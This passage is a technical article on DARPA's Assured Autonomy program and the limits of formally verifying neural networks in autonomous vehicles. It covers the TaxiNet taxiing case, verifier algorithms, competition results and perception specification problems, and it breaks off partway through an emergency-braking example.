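# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program: the limits and criticisms of its formal verification approach

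## What the program set out to prove

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. DARPA announced it in August 2017 and scheduled it to run from 2018 to 2022. The program was meant to produce methods and software for showing that vehicles relying on machine learning are safe, both before they enter service and while they operate. One example of such a vehicle is an aircraft that uses a neural network to interpret camera images. DARPA calls such a network a learning-enabled component, meaning a part of a system whose behavior comes from training data instead of written rules.

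Sandeep Neema, who managed the program at its launch, described the purpose of the research as "to guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments" in *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a set of slides for prospective bidders. In a footnote, he defined assurance more modestly, as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". A guarantee covers every case in a stated range, while confidence can also rest on tests and argument.

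### Why existing assurance methods do not fit

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance. They must show that the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Darren Cofer, who worked on the program at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, described the usual procedure in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). Engineers write test cases from the requirements, run them, and measure structural coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may contain a function that the requirements don't include. Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements that justify it.

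Neither check works for neural networks. A network runs nearly all of its code on every input, so a few tests reach full coverage but reveal nothing about unwanted behavior. No one can trace a neuron or a weight to a requirement either, because training, not a designer, set those values. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeated both objections and added that developers lack a settled way to tell whether their training examples are complete and representative.

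The Collins team wrote on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program's public website, that certification was a further barrier. Civil certification assumes that engineers completely specify and verify a component's correct behavior before it operates, and military buyers refer to the civil process. The software company Galois, which led another team, wrote on its project page, *Assured Learning*, that the rules make it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to put current neural networks in a flight control loop.

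For road vehicles, developers' idea was instead to run the automated vehicle until its accident rate was comparable to a human driver's. DARPA (2017) called this approach prohibitive in its launch announcement. Neema's slides cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but in DARPA's view it offers very little confidence about rare events with grave consequences. These objections to relying on tests alone do not show that proof would do better.

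### TaxiNet and the basic vocabulary

Boeing built an experimental taxiing system for the program, and researchers have used it as a test case ever since. The system relies on TaxiNet, a neural network described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). TaxiNet uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance to the left or right of the runway or taxiway centerline) and heading error (the angle between its direction and the centerline). A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Fremont and colleagues, two of whom worked at Boeing, called TaxiNet a simple prototype not intended for deployment. The program paid for part of their study.

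The camera, network, controller and aircraft form a closed loop, because the camera image determines how the controller steers the aircraft, and the aircraft's movement changes the next image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wrote this loop in three lines in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. In their notation, p is the sideways position, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed, L the distance between the front and back wheels, and Δt the time step, and a hat marks the network's estimate.

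φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

At the taxi speed of 5 meters per second, a heading error of 10 degrees carries the aircraft about 0.87 meters sideways in one second. If the network estimates the heading incorrectly, the controller steers wrongly, and the aircraft's new position changes the image used for the next estimate. High accuracy on single images is therefore not enough to show that the aircraft will stay on the runway.

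A specification is a precise, checkable statement of what a component or system must do. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Fremont and colleagues wrote it as □(CTE ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the cross-track error and the box means "at every moment". Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, instead used a limit of 2 meters, which professional pilots had given their industrial partner. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used 8 meters and a heading error of at most 35 degrees, based on the size of the taxiway. A claim that the system is safe has no definite meaning without a stated limit. All of these specifications are for the aircraft, and specifying what the network should do with each image is much harder.

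Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For a network that computes a function f, the property often takes this form:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∉ Y

A proof that no input in the set X leads to an output in the forbidden set Y can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test campaign can do. However, the proof holds only for the model, and only for inputs in X.

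### Two networks, one taxiing problem

Papers on the taxiing problem deal with two networks of very different sizes. The full TaxiNet takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that it has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and three dense layers, which connect every unit to every unit in the previous layer. Asaadi and colleagues, whom the program funded, report on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters for the network their partner supplied. They may have had another version or counted differently. The 24-layer figure is more specific and also appears in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025).

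Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built the reduced network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, a study DARPA partly funded. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to gray, divided it into 128 boxes and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each, which produced an image of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a new network on these images with three hidden layers and only 32 rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They kept it small partly so that Marabou, a program that checks properties of neural networks, could analyze it quickly.

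Katz and colleagues later used this small controller in a proof about the closed loop, funded by NASA and the National Science Foundation, not DARPA. The controller's input has about 1,700 times fewer numbers than the full image, and the proof does not apply to Boeing's network.

### Four technical areas and conditional evidence

The program organized its work around the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Neema divided the research into four technical areas. The first, Design for Assurance, included formal verification along with simulations meant to provoke unexpected behavior, ways of measuring test coverage, and system designs that preserve chosen properties. Teams in the second, Assurance Monitoring and Control, were to develop learning algorithms that respect safety limits and monitors that enforce those limits or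 detect when incoming data drift from the training data. The third, Dynamic Assurance, concerned assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation. The fourth supplied test vehicles and challenge problems. Organizations that won work in the fourth area could not win work in the other three, so no toolmaker set the tests for its own tools.

An idea that Neema called conditional evidence tied the areas together. He marked it E′ on his slides to distinguish it from ordinary evidence, E. Conditional evidence is a design-time result that holds only while its assumptions do. Suppose a team proves that the aircraft stays within 1.5 meters of the centerline provided the network's heading estimate is never wrong by more than 3 degrees. The proof goes into the assurance case together with its condition, and a monitor checks the condition while the aircraft taxis. Once the condition fails,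 the proof no longer supports the case, and the aircraft needs a fallback, such as stopping. DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, calls this arrangement "continual assurance," meaning that assurance is provisional at design time, then monitored and updated as the system and its surroundings change.

Păsăreanu and colleagues formalized the pattern for TaxiNet. In their notation, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that a component M guarantees property P in any system that satisfies assumption A. They established such a statement for the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They judged it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy A, so they proposed to check A during operation by monitoring the network's outputs.

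Conditional evidence thus makes the proof easier by shifting work to the monitor. The monitor has to check the assumption using only the vehicle's onboard equipment, and an aircraft that needs a network to estimate its position has no independent measure of its true position. Checking the 3-degree condition above would require a second, trustworthy source for the heading, without which even a sound proof may give no protection.

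Asaadi and colleagues built a statistical model of taxiing to illustrate a computable part of a dynamic assurance case. The model takes runway images and the network's estimates and returns the probability that the true cross-track error is below 2 meters. They left its use for updates during operation to later work.

### Targets and schedule

Neema planned three phases from May 2018 to April 2022, the first lasting 18 months and the other two 15 months each. He labeled the numbers he gave for the phases as illustrations and asked bidders to propose measures that suited their own methods.

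| Measure | Starting point in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of design-time analysis | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Monitoring overhead | none given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | none given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
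| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

A dimension here is one quantity in the system's state, such as position or speed. Overhead is the share of the vehicle's normal computing resources that the monitors use. Meeting the last target would have left 10 to 100 physical trials.

In camera-based systems such as the one in the taxiing problem, the difficulty lies in the image and in the size of the network that reads it. The first row of Neema's table measures only the dimensions of the state, and the taxiing problem has just two, cross-track and heading error. The table covered the image and the network only by grading the learned components as low, mid or high in complexity. A team could have met the dimension target without coming any closer to a proof about a full-size vision network.

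### Teams, platforms and reported results

For illustration, Neema's slides used an imaginary autonomous ship that had to obey the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The actual program worked in the air, on land and under water. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) named the main groups after the first phase:

- Boeing ran the aircraft tests, with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota belonged to the Collins team.
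- The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center worked with HRL Laboratories on the Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle.
- Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor.

Galois had its own partners at Purdue, Oregon State and Rice universities and the University of Texas at Austin.

According to DARPA, the Boeing group's small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it, and it stopped when something obscured the camera. HRL's software classified laser-scanner points as ground or not ground, with a proof that the method met certain correctness properties. The underwater vehicle used much less time and energy to finish its test mission. DARPA gave no figures for these results, and Neema said that "important work" remained before real-world use.

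*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an undated summary, contains the program's own list of its products, which includes a public toolbox, a community of researchers and practitioners, workshops, publications and a neural network verification competition. The summary also mentions a planned release of the tools through the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The tools are on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which lists eight entries under formal verification and one under assurance cases, although proof was only one part of the original design. The portal also includes the report of the 2021 verification competition, but it is unclear how the program supported the contest.

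Web searches have found no contractor's final report and no results measured against the 2017 targets. This is not evidence that the program missed them, because the targets were illustrative, each team was to bring its own measures, and DARPA may hold unpublished evaluations. For now, the technical papers are the best public record of how far each method got.

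## Proving properties of neural networks, and why size matters

A verifier is a program that carries out formal verification. Given a neural network and a set of inputs, it computes bounds on the possible outputs of each layer in turn. If every output within the last layer's bounds satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If not, the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It may also find a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

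### A worked example

Take a network with two neurons that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x in [−1, 1]. ReLU is the rectified linear unit, which sets negative values to zero. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and their sum, y, lies in [0, 2]. These bounds allow values above 1.5, so the proof fails, even though y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although no single x makes both output 1.

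Splitting the input at zero solves the problem. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

A neuron is undecided when the bounds on its input include both negative and positive values. Each undecided neuron may be on or off, so n of them can mean up to 2ⁿ cases. If all 32 rectified linear units in the reduced taxiing network were undecided, there could be about 4.3 billion cases. With 300 undecided units, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers seldom check every case, because many combinations are impossible and a proof may need to split only a few neurons into on and off cases. Still, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification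 Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known algorithm that is always fast.

Verification gets harder with a wider set of inputs as well as a larger network, because a wider set leaves more neurons undecided. A large network with a tiny input set can therefore be easier to verify than a small network with a wide input set.

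### Exact methods and approximations

Exact methods represent each neuron without error. One of them turns the network into a list of inequalities with a switch δ, equal to 0 or 1, for each neuron. If z is the neuron's weighted input, a its output, and M a number larger than any value it can reach, the inequalities are:

a ≥ z,  a ≥ 0,  a ≤ z + Mδ,  a ≤ M(1 − δ)

The constraints force a = z when δ = 0 and a = 0 when δ = 1. The solver has to search through combinations of these switches, of which there are again 2ⁿ.

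Other exact methods compute the set of all possible outputs as a collection of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Tran and Xiang conclude that the method does not scale to large networks. Their account is credible because they helped develop NNV, the verification tool of Vanderbilt University, one of the program's participants. NNV uses star sets, each consisting of a center point plus combinations of direction vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. A layer's weights change only the center and the directions, so applying them takes little computation. At an undecided neuron, NNV's exact method cuts the star in two, while its approximate method keeps a single, larger star. Star sets therefore reduce the computation at each step, but the number of stars in the exact method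 can still grow exponentially.

Linear bounds are another common approximation. For an undecided neuron whose input z lies between l and u, they are:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0,  ReLU(z) ≥ z,  ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the worked example, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split. The bounds are still loose at x = 0, where they allow y = 1 although the true value is 0. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

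Exact methods are slower than approximate ones, but given enough time they always reach an answer, and NNV's exact analysis can even construct the complete set of inputs that break a property. Approximate methods may not reach an answer. Their proofs are valid because the enlarged set contains every real output, but a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe. This is still an active research problem. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, describes the guarantees from existing relaxations as overly conservative and notes that the formulation that removes this conservatism is NP-hard. His compromise between the two gave consistently tighter bounds than a standard method and often matched the exact solution.

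The leading tools combine both approaches. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, computes linear bounds quickly on graphics processors and splits a problem only when the bounds are inconclusive.

### One moment of a flight and the whole flight

Marabou, the verifier for which Stanford researchers had kept their taxiing network small, was also used by Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev in a DARPA-funded study of collision avoidance in 2023. They examined a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from another aircraft, the intruder, and then back to its course. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second. It learned by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 meters of the intruder.

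The team did not try to verify a whole encounter. For closed loops with nonlinear motion, no algorithm can decide in every case which states the system will reach. They looked instead at the moment when the intruder is exactly 2,000 meters away and asked whether the network's next turn would let the distance shrink. For two aircraft at equal speed, the geometry reduces to a simple condition for keeping the distance:

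ωΔt ≤ ψ

Here ω is the turn rate, Δt is one second, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so the analysis needed this step. The team considered only relative headings within 3 degrees, where the network could still prevent the violation.

Marabou found violations at every sampled intruder angle. According to Cofer's summary, the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance, but it always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction if the two are less than 2,750 meters apart. In six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, the network met expectations only once. In a separate test, shifting the scaled inputs by 0.02 changed a strong left turn into a right turn.

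This is a good result for formal verification, since the network had already flown in a controlled test with two aircraft. But it does not show that a flight would end in a collision. The team did not trace a path from an ordinary starting position to the dangerous moment, and they thought the training simulations had rarely reached such conditions. They also had to fix the angle to the destination in each run, so no single run covered all positions, and a successful proof would have had the same gaps.

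Researchers have also verified other small networks together with the systems they control. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analyzed five of these networks, the switching between them and the motion of the aircraft, and guaranteed safety in every scenario they proposed. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian also proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe, assuming the aircraft's motion stays within stated limits. When he relaxed those limits, he found potentially unsafe encounters.

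A vertical version of the problem shows how much can depend on such assumptions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a yearly comparison of closed-loop verifiers. Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, advise a pilot to climb or descend. In one test, the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, two tools prove that the aircraft avoids the danger zone. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, both tools find a violation. Each answer took less than half a second. Because the networks are the same under both assumptions, a proof about the networks alone could not have shown whether the aircraft would avoid the danger zone.

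### Networks in isolation: the verification competition

Since 2020 developers have compared their tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Related problems are grouped into benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of the sixth round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That round had 16 regular benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones.

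The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems and left 4.6 percent undecided. This total says little about large networks, because 1,080 of the problems concern two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
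| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
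| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 of 6, all counterexamples |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Verifiers decided every problem for the largest network, VGGNet16, but left 37.5 percent undecided for the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided, although others change the whole image. Transformers also contain operations that are more complicated than rectified linear units and harder to bound. The undecided shares depend on the time limit, which was 100 seconds, and on the choice of problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, had removed the problems that a basic method could already prove.

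The last row shows that "solved" doesn't always mean proved, because finding a counterexample also counts. A counterexample takes only one bad input, whereas a proof has to cover the whole set. Nobody proved any property on the benchmark with the most inputs.

NNV did less well than the leaders, solving 110 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems and one of the 18 VGGNet16 problems. Its developers have added a method based on conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks and input sets. Conformal prediction runs the network on sampled inputs and uses the results to calculate a range that will contain new outputs with a stated probability. This guarantee does not exclude a rare failure.

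On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, far more than any other tool. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, 19 of the 190 answers counted as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues do not state which of NNV's methods produced those 19.

Other tools made errors too. One benchmark contained 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was false. NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 of them, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, 18. The organizers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding, so a proof about a network's mathematics may not hold when a particular processor runs the network. The organizers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

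The competition continued in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its aim as an objective comparison of scalability and speed. The organizers again ran every tool on standard hardware. Methods are still improving. A new way of choosing splits, now part of both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, has solved up to 57 percent more problems in tests.

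### Closed loops: little change in 2026

Progress has been slower for complete systems. In the 2026 closed-loop comparison, four tools were run on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found essentially no change in which cases were proved, disproved or left undecided. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes images as input.

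The difficulty is that the verifier has to bound the network's output and then the vehicle's movement repeatedly, and each round can loosen the bounds further. One drone benchmark has 12 state variables and spans 50 control steps over five seconds. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool related to α,β-CROWN, had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made each starting range 100 times narrower.

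A spacecraft docking problem remains unsolved. It has only four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's bounds grow until they are useless.

### How far better tools answer the criticism

Formal verification tools have improved greatly since the program began in 2018. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and one of them, nnenum, needed less than three seconds for most. VGGNet16 has far more parameters than the roughly two million reported for TaxiNet, and its input is of similar size. Size alone therefore no longer rules out verifying a network like TaxiNet, at least for small changes to a single image.

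Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In a robot navigation benchmark, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller with standard training and about 2 seconds for one trained to be robust over sets of inputs. Only teams that can retrain the network have this option.

The reply is much weaker for the safety of a moving vehicle. On one of the 2025 benchmarks, which involves camera movement, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimeter in either direction. If each proof covered a range that small, it would take 150,000 proofs to cover the 3 meters of sideways positions that Boeing's requirement allows, for one heading and one set of lighting conditions. Those proofs would still cover only the network's output for each image. The closed-loop tools that could connect those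 outputs to the aircraft's path work with far smaller networks.

Cofer said in 2023 that perception networks are the hardest to verify because of their size and their requirements. Faster verifiers help only with the problem of size.

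## Saying what a camera-based network should do

A faster verifier still needs a property to prove. For the aircraft as a whole, one line is enough: stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. The matching property for the network would look roughly like this:

x shows the runway from position p at heading θ ⇒ f(x) ≈ (p, θ)

The right side is ordinary mathematics, but the left side requires a formula for which arrays of pixels show a runway, and nobody has one. Katz and colleagues explained that they would have to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Even the reduced taxiing image, with 128 pixels and 256 shades of gray, allows about 10³⁰⁸ different pictures, and almost all of them are noise. Proving the property for every possible picture would not solve this, because noise has no correct heading.

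Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the main early statement of this problem. The program paid for part of their survey. If a network performs a task that mimics human perception, they wrote, a formal specification for that task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. They preferred to specify the whole system. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement is:

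G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

G means "at every moment", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not mention the network, so nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like.

This makes the requirement easy to state but not easy to prove. According to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. A system-level requirement simplifies only the property. The environment model must still specify which images can reach the network in each state. In rush-hour traffic, according to the paper, it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables. If the environment model is too permissive, the verifier reports failures in situations that never occur.

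### Robustness is not correctness

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which needs no description of a runway. The property starts from one recorded image x and a change δ that shifts no pixel by more than ε:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ

If f(x) is the heading estimate and τ is 1 degree, no such change moves the estimate by more than 1 degree. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) links the popularity of this property to the specification problem: researchers had not found a way to characterize a set of images, so they mostly proved properties that don't require such a characterization. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) is an example from aviation.

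A network that reports a heading of zero for every image is perfectly robust but useless. If the true heading is 3 degrees and a network estimates 8, a robustness proof with τ = 1 shows that its estimates for all nearby images are between 7 and 9 degrees, all of which are wrong. Engineers who know the true heading can use it in place of f(x) to prove correctness, but only for images within ε of the original image.

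Small pixel changes are also a poor match for the changes a camera encounters. A slight rotation alters many pixels a lot but barely changes what the picture shows, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, uses rotation as an example of what the usual distance measures miss. Katz and colleagues mention lighting and skid marks as other changes a camera may encounter. The textbook describes finding the right properties to verify as one of the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed.

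In their survey, Seshia and colleagues added that not all misclassifications are equally important. An error of 2 degrees may be harmless on the centerline and dangerous at the edge of the runway. They proposed a property called semantic robustness:

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Here s describes the scene in meaningful terms, such as the aircraft's position and the light, and R turns that description into an image. The property can cover a change of lighting, but someone has to supply R. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) suggested using a simulator, so that a proof would cover every image the simulator could generate, not only those in a test. For a closed loop, R also has to be simple enough for a verifier to bound. Researchers have therefore built perception surrogates, which are simpler models that replace the camera or both the camera and the network.

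### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network. This method trains a network that produces images (the generator) against one that distinguishes them from real images (the discriminator). DARPA did not fund this work.

The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from a 200-meter stretch of one runway. Positions ranged up to 11 meters to either side of the centerline, and headings up to 30 degrees from it. The images were reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, which matched the input of the small taxiing controller.

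The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latent variables that account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input creates a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing verifiers can analyze. Most verifiers could not handle the original generator's layers, so the team trained a plainer network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its images.

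The proof divides the aircraft's possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimeters wide and half a degree high. For each cell, the verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle over all images that the generator can make there. The equations of motion turn these into a range of next states. For example, the sideways position after one time step is at most

p_max + v Δt sin θ_max

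Every cell that this range touches counts as reachable. Repeating the calculation shows where the aircraft could go from any starting cell, though the rounding adds some extra cells.

From any position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. The result is inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft points outward. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks to a small region around the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

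The method overestimates that region. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, and it converged after 22 seconds with 661 cells still reachable. Analyzing two control steps together reduced the number to 240, about 1.5 percent of all cells.

The proof uses the edge of the runway, 10 meters from the centerline, as its limit, which is looser than Boeing's 1.5 meters. The aircraft may start 10 meters out, already beyond Boeing's limit, so meeting that limit would require a separate proof with a narrower set of starting positions.

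The guarantee also covers only images that the generator can make. Katz and colleagues cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near the limits often had flaws. They measured what the generator missed by computing the distance from each training image to the closest generated one, on a scale where 1 equals one pixel turned from white to black. They used distances because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so the proof itself probably covers few or none of the 10,000 simulator images. A robustness proof around each generated image could close this gap, and the team listed combining the two proofs as future work, along with covering other weather and times of day.

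### Measured error rates in place of camera and network

The full TaxiNet is too large for this method. Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, treated the network as a black box instead. They ran it on 11,108 images and counted how often each true state led to each estimate. For this purpose they sorted headings into three categories: roughly along the centerline, turned to one side, or turned to the other. The network put 4,748 of the 7,035 images with a heading along the centerline in the right category:

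4,748 / 7,035 ≈ 0.675

In the model, a random draw replaces the camera and network. When the aircraft points along the centerline, the controller receives the correct category with probability 0.675, a turn to one side with probability 0.304, and a turn to the other side with probability 0.021. In the version of the model that Păsăreanu and colleagues used to derive assumptions for a monitor, the network correctly classifies 95.7 percent of turns to one side but only 51.6 percent of turns to the other, and it classifies 37.7 percent of turns to that second side as no turn.

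Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, these draws form a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centerline. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the network's error rates.

The team also tested a run-time guard, which lets the system reject an unreliable network result. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, the guard passed 82.1 percent of the images and raised heading accuracy from 69.99 to 76 percent. Without the guard, the network assigns a wrong heading category to about 30 of every 100 images. With it, about 20 of those 30 would still reach the controller.

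All of these figures assume the same mix of conditions in operation as in the dataset, which matters because the network's accuracy varies with lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. Heading accuracy is 91.25 percent in the bright set and 53.87 percent in the dark one. When the aircraft is centered and aligned in the dark, the network reports the correct state 499 times and a turn to one side 621 times.

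The resulting failure probabilities cover two stretches of 20 time steps. They are worst cases for an aircraft with a probability of at least about 0.9 of starting centered and aligned.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One set of error rates for all images | 0.307 |

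The last row follows the 2023 method, and its single figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for darkness. Even the best result, a 3 percent chance of failure in 40 steps, is poor for an aircraft, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

The 2025 method can also handle lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that each stretch, bright or dark, fails with probability at most ε when it starts from a suitable range of states, and that it leaves the surviving aircraft within the same range. Then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most

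1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.01 and 50 stretches, the bound is 0.395. The rule works only for conditions that have their own dataset. Neither set of error rates applies to fog, for instance, unless the images include it.

Another weakness is that the model treats errors at successive steps as independent. While the aircraft stays aligned, five wrong headings in a row would have a probability of about 0.325⁵, or 0.004. Real camera images a moment apart are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one error may well cause the next four. Separating bright from dark images removes some of this dependence, but some remains within each set. The calculated failure probabilities could therefore be too low even if every error rate is correct.

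### Emergency braking: from 38 percent open to none

Cai and colleagues also applied the generative method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The US Air Force, the Navy and the National Science Foundation funded them. The car's state again has two dimensions, distance from the obstacle (up to 60 meters) and speed (up to 30 meters per second), which a grid divides into 10,000 cells. The images are 32 by 32 pixels. Simulations found a crash in 3,463 cells. The verifier proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868, or about 39 percent, undecided.

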